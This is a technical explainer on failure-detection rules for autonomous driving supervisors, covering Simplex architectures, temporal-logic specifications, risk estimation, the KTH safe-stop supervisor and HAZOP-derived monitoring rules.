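# Failure-detection rules for autonomous driving supervisors, and why they are hard to specify formally

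## What a driving supervisor is and what its rules must decide

A driving supervisor is a second channel in an automated vehicle that checks the main driving system and takes over when that system fails. The main system, which engineers call the nominal channel, perceives the road through cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. The supervisor does less and usually has simpler parts. Its monitor checks signals against a set of rules, some about the health of the vehicle's systems and some about the traffic around it. When the signals break a rule, or are about to, the supervisor brakes or takes full control.

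In an ordinary car, the human driver fills this role. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of much of the industry's vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Up to Level 2, a person must watch the road the whole time. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to, so the vehicle must handle its own failures. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren et al., 2018) describes the two-channel arrangement for such vehicles.

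Two terms define the limits of the supervisor's job. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the driving system, for example motorways in daylight without snow. The minimal risk condition is a stable state that the vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. People can disagree about which stops qualify, since a car stopped on the hard shoulder faces different risks from one stopped in the middle lane at night. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the SAE term ambiguous.

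On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as resting on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. An amendment proposed two weeks earlier, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), concerned how an automated driving feature responds to failures, and named fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions. A vehicle can respond in these ways only to a failure that some rule has identified.

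### From fault to hazardous event

The vocabulary of failure comes from research on dependable computers, especially *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect, such as a wrong line of code or a cracked solder joint. It can lie dormant for years until something activates it and it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system, such as a list of nearby objects that omits a cyclist. If the error propagates until it changes what the system does, the result is a failure, such as the car pulling out in front of the cyclist. In Laprie's slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, the chain then starts again, because the failure of one component acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

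In driving, the chain has one more step, because a failure becomes a hazardous event only in surroundings where it may lead to harm. Failing to detect cyclists matters at a busy junction but not in an empty car park, so a hazardous event is a combined state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

Törngren and colleagues trace hazardous events to four sources, including random hardware faults and systematic faults. Random hardware faults occur unpredictably as parts age or break, such as when a radar loses power on the motorway. Systematic faults are mistakes in design or programming, and every vehicle with the same software has them. For example, a sign error that appears only in tight left-hand bends would steer every car in the fleet towards the kerb on those bends.

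Performance limitations involve no defect. A camera-based detector that works as built can still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The remaining source is the operational situation. For example, if a lorry sheds its load, a car with every component working might have two seconds to respond to a steel beam in its lane.

Some of these sources of failure are easier to detect from inside the vehicle than others. A radar without power stops sending data, and a simple check on the data stream will catch it. The detector that misses the pedestrian keeps sending well-formed messages about an empty road, which may be identical to those it sends when the road really is empty.

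In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count a service as failed when it departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A monitor that compares behaviour with a written specification can detect only the first kind of failure.

### Why a second copy is not enough

Installing the nominal channel twice protects well against random hardware faults, since two radars rarely fail at the same time. Törngren and colleagues give three reasons why this duplication does not solve the wider problem.

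A supervisor that duplicates the driving system is as hard to assure as the original. If nobody can show that one perception system based on neural networks is safe enough, engineers who add a second one of the same complexity still need the same proof.

Both channels can also fail from one cause. Identical software contains identical mistakes, and identical cameras face the same sun. Engineers have long tried to escape this by having separate teams write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote, a method known as N-version programming. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, examined it in a 2001 article, which Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarise. In Sha's simple model a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E the effort spent on it. Take C as 1 and split the effort among three teams. Each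 version then has reliability r = e^(−3/E), and a majority vote among the three succeeds with probability

3r² − 2r³.

With E = 10, a single version built with the whole budget has a reliability of 0.905, and three voting versions that split the budget have 0.833. Foo reports that the single version is nearly always more reliable. Under the formula, however, the three versions become more reliable above an effort of about 22, where a single version is already about 96% reliable. Road vehicles have to be far more reliable than that, so the split budget is a weak objection to using voting versions in cars.

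The assumption that the versions fail independently is a more serious problem. According to Foo's summary, Sha objects that no method can guarantee independence. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, adds that even small probabilities of correlated faults sharply reduce the gain. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that hits both channels, both will fail together roughly once in a million hours.

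Two driving systems can produce different plans that are both acceptable, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily reveal a fault, as it would between two computers adding the same numbers. If one system steers left around a stalled car and the other steers right, averaging the two plans would send the vehicle into it. A separate component has to choose between the plans, and it needs rules about what is safe.

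The industry has largely moved to channels with unequal roles. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) describes how a working group compared published designs for highly automated driving. The designs the group judged most suitable share a pattern called Doer/Checker/Fallback, in which one subsystem drives, another checks its output, and a third brings the vehicle to safety if the check fails. The nominal channel is the doer, and the supervisor combines the other two roles. Fraunhofer still considers making the subsystems sufficiently independent a key challenge.

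### The Simplex architecture

The classic form of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in the same 2001 article. He later explained it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They allow the fast program to rearrange a list but not to add, delete or alter items, and a short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program contains.

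No such check exists for driving, because nobody can tell from a single steering command alone whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking the command's consequence instead. A Simplex system has a complex high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and decision logic between them. The logic accepts a command if the simple controller can still recover from the resulting state, and rejects it otherwise.

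The set of such states is the recovery region, and a car can leave it well before it hits anything. For example, a car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the switch to the simple controller takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres before braking begins. The decision logic must therefore act by the time the car is 35 metres from the wall.

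For systems with well-behaved equations, engineers can compute the region before the system ever runs. Foo's summary gives the method. The physical and safety limits form a many-sided shape in the space of all possible states x. Inside it, engineers look for the largest ellipsoid of the form

V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ 1

such that V keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge. Here P is a matrix that fixes the ellipsoid's shape, and V is known as a Lyapunov function. A state that starts inside the ellipsoid then stays inside and settles at the target. The switching rule is to hand over at the ellipsoid's boundary.

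This gives the supervisor a rule backed by a proof. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one derived from the 747's control laws. The aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise. For the proof to hold, engineers must show, under a stated fault model, that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault in the model. The position paper *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) stresses that drawing the two parts as separate boxes in a diagram establishes none of this. The safety case must also examine shared sensors, power, processors and memory, and show that the decision logic detects hazards early enough.

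Törngren and colleagues identify a more basic condition, the closed-world assumption. The designer decides in advance which states, disturbances and faults can occur, and the proof covers only those. The same position paper gives the example of a low-friction patch of road. If the car approaching the wall can brake at only 2 m/s² there, it needs 110 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. Even if it follows its rule exactly, a supervisor whose envelope assumes dry asphalt will hand over 75 metres too late.

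Recent papers report this limit in practice. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a swinging pendulum and for a small wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they could compute the recovery region with Lyapunov methods. They note that in complex cases it is difficult to write equations that include the unsafe situations a system may meet. For the rover, they used a hand-set envelope, a type of rule that can limit speed and distance to obstacles. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that the switching logic depends on how well engineers can characterise the recoverable region. Some of the methods it reviews extend the calculation of this region while the system runs. This keeps the region more current but still requires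 a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. It is also disputed whether such a supervisor stays simple enough to trust.

### A rule in words and in symbols

A human driver can follow the rule "keep a safe distance", but it is too imprecise for a program to check. A formal specification states a requirement in mathematical language precise enough for a program to check or prove it. *Using Formal Methods and Object-Oriented Analysis to Reverse Engineer Shuttle Software* describes such specifications for the Space Shuttle, which were meant to be more precise than an English paragraph and easier to read than optimised source code.

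Rules for driving concern time, so engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "always" and "eventually". Let g be the gap to the car ahead and s the safe gap, both in metres and both changing from moment to moment. The rule "the gap is always at least the safe gap" becomes

□ (g ≥ s).

The part in brackets is true or false at each instant. The box means "always", so the whole formula is true of a drive only if the part in brackets is true at every instant. If the safe gap stays at 30 metres and the recorded gaps are 40, 33 and 28 metres, the formula is false for that drive.

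A diamond, ◇, means "eventually", and engineers can attach a time limit to it. The rule "whenever the gap is too small, the car restores it within two seconds" reads

□ (g < s → ◇[0,2] g ≥ s),

where the arrow stands for "if … then". This version tolerates a car that cuts in, which the stricter rule does not. Under □ (g ≥ s), a driver who swerves into the lane eight metres ahead makes the formula false although the nominal channel did nothing wrong.

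A monitor has to evaluate these formulas during the drive, using only data from the drive so far. A single bad instant violates an "always" rule, but the monitor can't confirm that the rule holds while the drive continues. For a supervisor, a violation is also a late signal, because the danger has already begun once the gap is smaller than the safe gap. Many monitors therefore track the margin, g − s, and act while it is still positive.

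A proof about □ (g ≥ s) takes g and s as given, but the hardest questions are how to determine them. On the road, g is a sensor's estimate of the distance to whichever object the software identifies as the car ahead, and s depends on tyres, road surface and how hard the other driver may brake.

### False alarms and missed failures

A supervisor can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. For example, it may mistake an overhead sign for an obstacle and cause the car to brake hard on a clear motorway. Both errors can hurt people. Even a false alarm is dangerous, because the car may be hit from behind when it brakes.

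Either mistake can arise in the monitor or in the rule. The monitor may measure the gap wrongly, or it may measure the gap correctly but apply a rule that is too strict for dense city traffic or too lax for ice. Better sensors will not fix a bad rule. Rules that trigger early in the chain, on errors inside the nominal channel, leave more time to act, but many errors never lead to harm, and each of those produces a false alarm. Rules that trigger only on a hazardous event raise fewer needless alarms but may leave no room to brake. Engineers use the term "permissiveness" for the freedom a supervisor leaves the vehicle to do its job.

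Engineers and researchers hold four main views on where the rules should come from. Some start with hazard analysis, systematically working out what could go wrong with a particular vehicle in its ODD and writing a rule for each case. Others look for a few general laws of safe motion, such as a formula for the safe gap, and prove that a car which obeys them will not cause a collision. A third group uses data to train a monitor to recognise the conditions in which the nominal channel tends to fail. A fourth group expects any set of rules to be incomplete and focuses on finding the gaps and revising the rules for as long as the vehicles are on the road.

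## Rules about the driving system and rules about the road

Engineers write internal safety constraints, which cover the health of the nominal channel and the vehicle platform, and external safety constraints, which cover the driving situation. A failed radar violates an internal constraint even on an empty road, while a lorry swerving into the lane can violate an external constraint even when every part of the car works. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* bases its takeover logic on this distinction.

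### Checking the driving system

The easiest evidence to get about the nominal channel comes from the channel itself. Many components test themselves and raise an error flag when a test fails. A component that has crashed can't raise a flag, so engineers add a watchdog, a timer that the component must reset at regular intervals. For example, if a planner doesn't reset its 100-millisecond timer in time, the timer runs out and the supervisor treats the planner as failed, whatever the cause.

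A program can reset its timer on schedule and still produce wrong output. Plausibility checks catch some of these errors by comparing a value with physical limits or another source of data. If two position readings a tenth of a second apart differ by 40 metres, the car would have had to travel at 400 m/s, so at least one reading is wrong.

The supervisor can also compare the trajectory that the nominal channel planned with the one the car is following. Suppose the plan keeps the car in the middle of its lane and the car is 80 centimetres to the left. The steering motor may be failing, the road may be icy or the position estimate may be off. The supervisor doesn't need to identify the cause, so this one check covers many faults, but it can't detect a bad plan that the car follows exactly.

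*HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for driverless racing cars, similarly groups faults into software component faults, data faults and unsafe behaviour of the car. It assumes that all its monitors work. That is a substantial assumption for internal constraints, because a broken watchdog that never raises an alarm gives the same output as a working watchdog on a healthy planner.

### Defining an acceptable driving scenario

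Törngren and colleagues express external constraints in a notation from *Requirements-based Monitors for Real-Time Systems* (Peters and Parnas, 2002). The notation starts from the relevant physical quantities, such as positions, speeds and the state of the road. St is the set of all possible combinations of their values.

Two functions describe how these quantities change. The function mᵗ gives the monitored quantities at each moment, meaning those that should affect what the car does, such as the position and speed of the vehicle ahead. The function cᵗ gives the controlled quantities, meaning those that the car can change, such as its own speed and direction. The superscript t marks a function of time and is not a power. Some quantities can belong to both groups. A driving scenario is the pair

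dᵗ = (mᵗ, cᵗ),

and D is the set of driving scenarios. The external safety constraint, ESC, is the part of D that counts as acceptable:

ESC = { dᵗ ∈ D : R̂(mᵗ, Δt) < R_max }.

A scenario is acceptable as long as its estimated risk over the next Δt seconds, R̂, stays below a limit, R_max. The rule uses an estimate because nobody can measure the true risk during a drive.

This definition covers pedestrians, cut-ins and stalled cars, whereas a rule such as "keep a 30-metre gap" covers one situation. Engineers can still use hazard analysis to decide which situations the constraint has to bound. But this generality leaves nearly all the content to the risk estimate, R̂. The formula is exact, but two supervisors that implement it could behave quite differently if their risk estimates differ. The estimates could differ even on the same data, because each depends on an assumption about what the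 car itself will do in the next Δt seconds. The same closing gap looks harmless if the assumption is that the car will brake, but dangerous if it is that the car will hold a constant speed.

### Who takes over, and when

Törngren and colleagues consider the cases in which control might transfer. In the simplest case, the nominal channel reports its own error and the supervisor takes over without waiting for danger on the road, because a channel that has reported a fault may not respond to the next hazard.

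The nominal channel may also report nothing while the car breaks a rule in a known situation, for example by driving too close to the car ahead on a clear motorway. Designers built the channel to handle that situation, so the violation suggests the channel has failed, and the supervisor takes over.

If another driver causes the hazard, the supervisor acts only if the nominal channel does not. The nominal channel has better perception and planning, and can often make a small correction where the supervisor would stop the car. The paper also divides responsibilities between the two channels in a table, but marks some entries as unresolved.

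An example with invented numbers shows how the cases differ. A car travels at 25 m/s behind a van at 15 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The supervisor predicts three seconds ahead, assuming both vehicles hold their speeds. It measures the gap exactly, but its estimate of the closing speed has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The collision probability is the chance that the gap closes completely within three seconds. The supervisor multiplies this probability by a severity weight of 20, on an arbitrary scale where R_max is 1.

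| Gap | Time to contact at constant speed | Collision probability within 3 s | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4.0 s | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| 36 m | 3.6 s | 2.3% | 0.46 |
| 35 m | 3.5 s | 4.8% | 0.96 |
| 34 m | 3.4 s | 9.1% | 1.8 |
| 30 m | 3.0 s | 50% | 10 |
| 25 m | 2.5 s | 95% | 19 |

The car breaks the rule when its gap to the van falls just below 35 metres. Suppose the supervisor can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car closes 5 metures during the delay and another 8.3 metres while it slows to the van's speed, so the supervisor must trigger the brakes by the time the gap is 13.3 metres to avoid contact. That leaves it about 2.2 seconds after the violation.

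If the planner's watchdog times out when the gap is still 50 metres, the supervisor takes over immediately, although the estimated risk is practically zero. If the planner is working and starts to brake gently, at 3 m/s², just as the car breaks the rule, the estimated risk peaks at about 1.1 and falls back under the limit after two-thirds of a second. A supervisor that took over at the first violation would interrupt a normal manoeuvre. If the nominal channel has missed the van and does nothing, the gap is 25 metres after one second and the estimated risk is 19. The supervisor should brake then, with more than a second to spare.

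In this example, the supervisor can therefore tell the healthy channel from the failed one by waiting one second. But if the van cut in 16 metres ahead at the same closing speed, the supervisor would have less than 0.3 seconds before its last chance to intervene, which is too short to see whether the estimated risk comes down. It could read the nominal channel's brake command sooner, but a command to brake doesn't show that the braking is hard enough.

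The formula doesn't show how much each setting matters. Here, the choice of Δt, which can look like a technical detail, has a far larger effect than the judgement about how bad the crash would be. Doubling the severity weight moves the trigger from 35 to 36 metres, a tenth of a second earlier. Increasing Δt from three seconds to four moves it to 47 metres, more than a second earlier.

### The same violation from two causes

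The takeover logic treats a mistake by the nominal channel differently from a mistake by another driver, but Törngren and colleagues point out that either can produce the same violation. A 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s can arise because the van's driver merged carelessly or because the nominal channel misjudged the van's speed, and the inputs to R̂ are the same in both cases.

The ambiguity comes from a change to the original scheme. Peters and Parnas write a requirement as a relation, REQ(mᵗ, cᵗ), which is true when the machine responds acceptably to outside events and false when it misbehaves. In the external constraint, cᵗ is part of the scenario, but R̂ takes only mᵗ. The constraint therefore limits how dangerous the situation may become, not how the car may respond, and other road users can break it on their own.

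Engineers could go back to judging the response. The rule that the car must restore a lost gap within two seconds does this, but the monitor then can't detect that the nominal channel has failed until the two seconds have passed. In the van example, that would leave 0.2 seconds.

Later designs respond to unsafe conditions without determining their cause. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an arbitrator that chooses among several driving channels and gives each a safety indicator. If the selected channel's indicator falls to an "unsafe" threshold, whether because of a bad plan or a bad driver, and no other channel qualifies, the arbitrator switches to an escape trajectory.

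BMW took a related approach in its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a "comfort channel" that drives the car using all the sensors together. Separate radar, camera and lidar channels each compute a safety constraint, and the system switches to a fallback trajectory if the car's current state violates two or more of these constraints. In the paper's simplified version, each sensor channel checks a safety distance that depends on speed, and emergency braking starts only if the comfort channel has not responded sufficiently.

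Without diagnosing a fault, such a design can satisfy the condition that the supervisor acts only if the nominal channel does not. Engineers set the limit at a point that a healthy nominal channel would rarely let the car reach. This works as long as the remaining distance is enough for the fallback, but a sudden cut-in can leave too little.

### What the risk estimate assumes

All of this depends on R̂, and a recent method shows what goes into such a number. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as the expected severity of a collision:

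R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz.

Here z is the other vehicle's uncertain position, heading and speed, p(z) is the probability density of each combination, and s(z) is the severity of the resulting collision. The integral runs over all combinations in which the two vehicles touch. To compute the integral quickly, the method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles. The circles enclose the vehicle's real outline, so approximating the shapes this way can't make the collision probability too low.

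That guarantee concerns geometry and takes p(z) as given. The method assumes that errors in position, heading and speed are independent and that the automated car knows its own motion exactly. The worked version also assumes that the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped). Real errors often occur together. For example, software that confuses two vehicles can get position, heading and speed all wrong.

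The method was tested on five simulated encounters: a head-on collision, a rear-end collision and three side collisions. In each, both vehicles kept a constant speed and passed through each other. Such tests can show that the estimate rises at the right time and distinguishes between types of impact, but not that it predicts what a frightened driver will do in the next three seconds. The method also gives the risk only at a single instant, so a supervisor that looks ahead by Δt needs its own forecast of where everyone will be.

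Severity needs judgement as well. In the worked version it depends on impact speed and on the factor

mₑmₒ / (mₑ + mₒ),

where mₑ and mₒ are the masses of the automated car and the other road user. For two cars of 1,500 kg the factor is 750 kg. For the same car and a pedestrian of 75 kg it is about 71 kg. At the same impact speed and with equal weights, hitting the pedestrian would therefore count as less than a tenth as severe as hitting the car, although the pedestrian is far more likely to die. The formula includes adjustable weights, and engineers who used it around pedestrians would have to correct the imbalance through them. R_max has no meaning until somebody has set those weights.

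The most basic assumption behind the integral is that the perception software has already found the object. If no sensor has reported an object, the software computes no integral for it and adds nothing to the calculated risk.

### When both sets of rules miss

Törngren and colleagues think it is infeasible to cover every hazardous event, and they let each set of rules compensate for gaps in the other, which often works. For example, a programming mistake may make the planner steer towards the kerb without raising a flag. If the car follows the faulty plan exactly, the internal checks find nothing, but an external constraint on the distance to the kerb can catch the error. Conversely, a GPS receiver that fails on an empty road creates no immediate collision risk, but an internal check detects the failure before the car reaches traffic.

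Both sets of rules can miss the failure when a camera doesn't detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The internal checks pass. If the supervisor computes the estimated risk R̂ from the driving system's own list of objects, which omits the pedestrian, R̂ stays close to zero until the car hits the pedestrian, so a stricter R_max would not help.

Whether the supervisor has its own sensors therefore matters more here than the number of rules. Peters and Parnas distinguish a software monitor, which reads the inputs and outputs of the system it checks, from a system monitor, which observes the world with its own devices. A system monitor with a radar might avoid the camera's mistake, which a software monitor would inherit.

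Werling and colleagues give an example of how much separate sensors can help. Suppose a car with three sensors meets 1,000 pedestrians. The first sensor misses none of them, the second misses one and the third misses two. From these counts, they estimate the sensors' miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails if at least two miss. If the misses are independent, this happens about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Establishing that rate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

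The paper assumes independence only for a first analysis, and shared causes reduce the gain here as they do with duplicated channels. If heavy spray hid the pedestrian from two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often, and the original 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case. Likewise, combining internal and external constraints helps only to the extent that they miss different failures.

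### The supervisor on KTH's Research Concept Vehicle

*Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes a supervisor with formally verified rules that engineers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Chalmers and the company Zenuity put on a real car. They used the Research Concept Vehicle, an experimental electric car with cameras, lidars and GPS. The car had to drive itself by road from one car park to another.

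The supervisor activates a safe-stop planner after any of three events: the GPS fails, the road planner finds no route, or the car-park planner finds no path. The safe-stop planner has a library of precomputed stopping trajectories. It selects those that fit the current speed, discards any that would hit an obstacle, and picks the best of the rest based on where and when the car would stop. If it finds no suitable trajectory, the supervisor applies the emergency brake.

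All three triggers are internal constraints. The safe-stop planner accounts for obstacles when choosing where to stop, but no rule about traffic can trigger the stop. The experiment therefore implements the better-defined half of the scheme and leaves out R̂.

The authors wrote seven requirements in temporal logic. The supervisor must always end up in a proper final state, and the car must always come to rest eventually. The car may stop at its goal only if it had a known path for the whole trip, and it may not drive past the end of one path without the next. A safe stop requires an error and a successful safe-stop plan, and an emergency stop requires an error and a failed one. The last requirement says that an error must lead to one of the two kinds of stop:

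□ (SensorFailure → ◇ (SafeStop ∨ EmergencyStop)),

where ∨ means "or".

The diamond in this formula has no time limit, so a car that drove on for ten minutes after losing GPS and then stopped would satisfy it. Peters and Parnas note that an open-ended "eventually" is rarely strong enough for a real system, and advise replacing it with a deadline, which a monitor can also check. The formula also covers only sensor failures, while the English version covers any error.

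The printed requirement for a safe stop has another problem. It joins four possible errors with "or", then adds the success of the safe-stop plan with "and", without brackets around the errors. By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the condition about the plan applies only to the last error. A safe stop after a GPS failure would then satisfy the formula even without a successful plan. The verified code may group the terms correctly, but the slip shows how easily a formal specification can differ from the sentence it should express.

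To check the requirements, the researchers translated the supervisor by hand into the input language of SPIN, a program that explores every state a model can reach, and added simplified models of the other components. SPIN confirmed all seven requirements in 247 seconds. The researchers also tested a deliberately false claim, that the car never reaches its goal, and SPIN refuted it in 0.6 seconds. This ruled out the possibility that the model met its safety rules only because the car could never finish a trip.

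The engineers then ran one scenario in simulation and on the real car. The car left the parking area and joined the road, and the engineers injected a simulated GPS failure. In both runs, the car stopped beside the road, outside the active lanes.

The road test exercised one trigger, and the engineers supplied the failure signal, so it gives no evidence about a GPS receiver that keeps reporting a confident but wrong position. Krook and colleagues leave the detection of hazardous states to future research and call it non-trivial. Their proof also assumes that every other component behaves as modelled, including the single controller that follows both the normal and the safe-stop trajectories. They don't know how to guarantee a safe stop if the brakes or steering fail. If the safe-stop planner finds no trajectory, the emergency brake will probably leave the car in an active lane, which is riskier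 than stopping at the roadside.

KTH used the architecture in a test platform called AD-EYE, whose safety channel follows the design by Törngren and colleagues. In one *demo video*, a simulated car has a fault in an object detection function. The safety channel takes over and stops the car off the road, then the nominal channel restarts and resumes the trip. This fault is closer to the failures that matter most, but the team again injected it.

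Some of the same researchers later addressed the earlier proof's assumption that the other components are correct. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) prove that a safety requirement for the whole function holds if each component behaves like its formal model. They then make each model a requirement on its component, and the component's developers have to show that the requirement is met.

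Developers can't show with certainty that a perception system meets its requirements. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. They write that intensive testing will always find cases that violate it. A proof that assumes the requirement is met doesn't cover the car's behaviour in those cases.

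## Deriving the rules from hazard analysis

The proof for KTH's car shows that its supervisor reacts correctly to three triggers, but not whether the car needs a fourth. Engineers who derive their rules from hazard analysis first try to determine which triggers are needed, by listing the hazards and writing a rule for each one the supervisor can mitigate. A program then determines which intervention to trigger in each situation.

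Every rule derived this way has a recorded reason, so an assessor can trace the rule back to a hazard. Engineers who extend the ODD from daylight to night can also see which entries in the analysis they have to revisit. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, note that safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require traceable evidence from requirements through design to implementation.

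The argument for automating the last step is that people make mistakes with formulas, such as the missing brackets in KTH's safe-stop requirement. LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, warns that writing and checking such rules by hand can be tedious and error-prone. Its Safety MOnitoring Framework, which Mathilde Machin and colleagues presented in *SMOF* (2018), generates them automatically. If an exhaustive search finds no acceptable set of rules, the engineers learn that the design lacks something or that their requirements are too strict, while they can still change either. The worked examples come from factory and airport robots, which are slower than cars and operate in more controlled places.

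### From guide words to hazards

SMOF starts with a hazard analysis based on HAZOP (hazard and operability), which the process industries have used since the 1970s. An analyst takes a parameter of a chemical plant, such as flow, and combines it with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "reverse". "Flow" and "reverse" suggest a product running backwards through a pipe, and the analyst then looks for the causes and consequences of this, and for protection against it.

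A robot has no such obvious list of parameters. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes them from diagrams in UML, a standard graphical notation for describing systems. The diagrams cover the conditions for each task, the messages that people and the machine exchange, and the machine's operating modes. The analyst applies every relevant guide word to every element. For a driverless shuttle, applying "late" to the message "close the door" would identify the hazard of the shuttle pulling away with its door open.

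One of Guiochet's examples is a robotic walker that helps patients stand up. One condition for this task is that the robot is in front of the patient. The guide word "no" negates that condition, so the deviation is that the patient tries to stand without the robot in place and may fall. The task has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, giving 54 possible deviations. For every deviation that makes sense, the analyst records the effect, severity, possible causes and a recommendation, and assigns the resulting hazard a number.

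Guiochet reports three robot projects in which one analyst did most of the HAZOP-UML work in less than half a month. For the walker, an ordinary workshop of safety and robotics experts had found six hazards. The HAZOP-UML analysis found the same six and ten more, including the possibility that the robot gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

### Turning a hazard into a rule

*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes the remaining steps of SMOF and extends them. The engineer first restates each hazard as a safety invariant, a condition on quantities that the monitor can observe. For example, the hazard "dangerous velocity" becomes the invariant v < v_max. Any state that violates the invariant is catastrophic, and the model treats it as irreversible.

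The other states are either safe or warning states. From a warning state, the system can reach a catastrophic state in one step. To create warning states for speed, the engineer sets a safety margin below v_max, wide enough for the monitor to react and the brakes to take effect in the worst case. Speeds below the margin are then safe, speeds inside it are warning states, and speeds at or above v_max are catastrophic.

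The engineer then describes the available interventions. Each removes some of the possible next steps and may have preconditions. Braking prevents the speed from rising to the next class, but only if the monitor triggers it just as the speed enters the margin. If the monitor waits until the speed is almost at v_max, the brakes act too late.

A strategy assigns interventions to the warning states. SMOF accepts a strategy only if it meets two requirements, written in a temporal logic that covers every possible future of the system. The safety requirement is

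AG ¬cata,

where AG means "in every possible future, at every moment", ¬ means "not", and cata stands for a catastrophic state. A supervisor that never released the brakes would satisfy it. The second requirement, permissiveness, excludes that solution:

AG EF s, for every non-catastrophic state s.

EF means "in some possible future, eventually". Masson uses the term universal permissiveness for the requirement that the system can still reach s, whatever has happened so far. Simple permissiveness, written EF s, is weaker and only requires that the system can reach s from its starting state. It therefore allows an intervention that leaves the robot permanently stuck.

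SMOF searches for strategies using NuSMV, a model checker that, like SPIN, explores the states a model can reach. The search assigns interventions to one warning state at a time and abandons any partial strategy that cannot succeed. For the speed invariant, it returns a single strategy, which is to brake whenever the speed is inside the margin.

Permissiveness in this sense is a fairly weak guarantee. A supervisor that stopped a car fifty times an hour would satisfy it, provided the car could set off again each time. The requirement excludes supervisors that make a task impossible, but the harm from false alarms in traffic has to be measured separately.

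### A robot arm and a shuttle door

Masson's clearest example is a factory robot made by KUKA, with an arm on a mobile platform. The arm must not be extended when the platform moves at or above a set speed. The monitor observes three speed classes and two arm positions, so the model has six states.

| Platform speed | Arm | Kind of state | Strategy with brakes only | Strategy with brakes and arm block |
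|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Folded | Safe | None needed | None needed |
| Low | Extended | Safe | None needed | None needed |
| In the margin | Folded | Warning | Brake | Block the arm |
| In the margin | Extended | Warning | Brake | Brake |
| Above the limit | Folded | Warning | Never reached | Block the arm |
| Above the limit | Extended | Catastrophic | Never reached | Never reached |

Suppose the monitor can only brake. When the platform is moving fast with the arm folded, nothing is wrong yet, but the arm could extend at any moment and braking wouldn't prevent it. The monitor can avoid the catastrophic state only by keeping the platform below the limit even when the arm is folded. The robot can then never travel fast, so the strategy fails the permissiveness requirement and SMOF reports no solution.

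The engineers then add a second intervention, which keeps a folded arm from extending. SMOF now finds one strategy, in which the monitor blocks the arm if it is folded when the speed enters the margin, and brakes if it is already extended. The robot can use its full speed range and still extend its arm when it slows down. Blocking the arm also makes braking dependable, because the arm can't extend at higher speeds. The monitor therefore only has to brake when the speed rises into the margin, which is early enough for braking to work.

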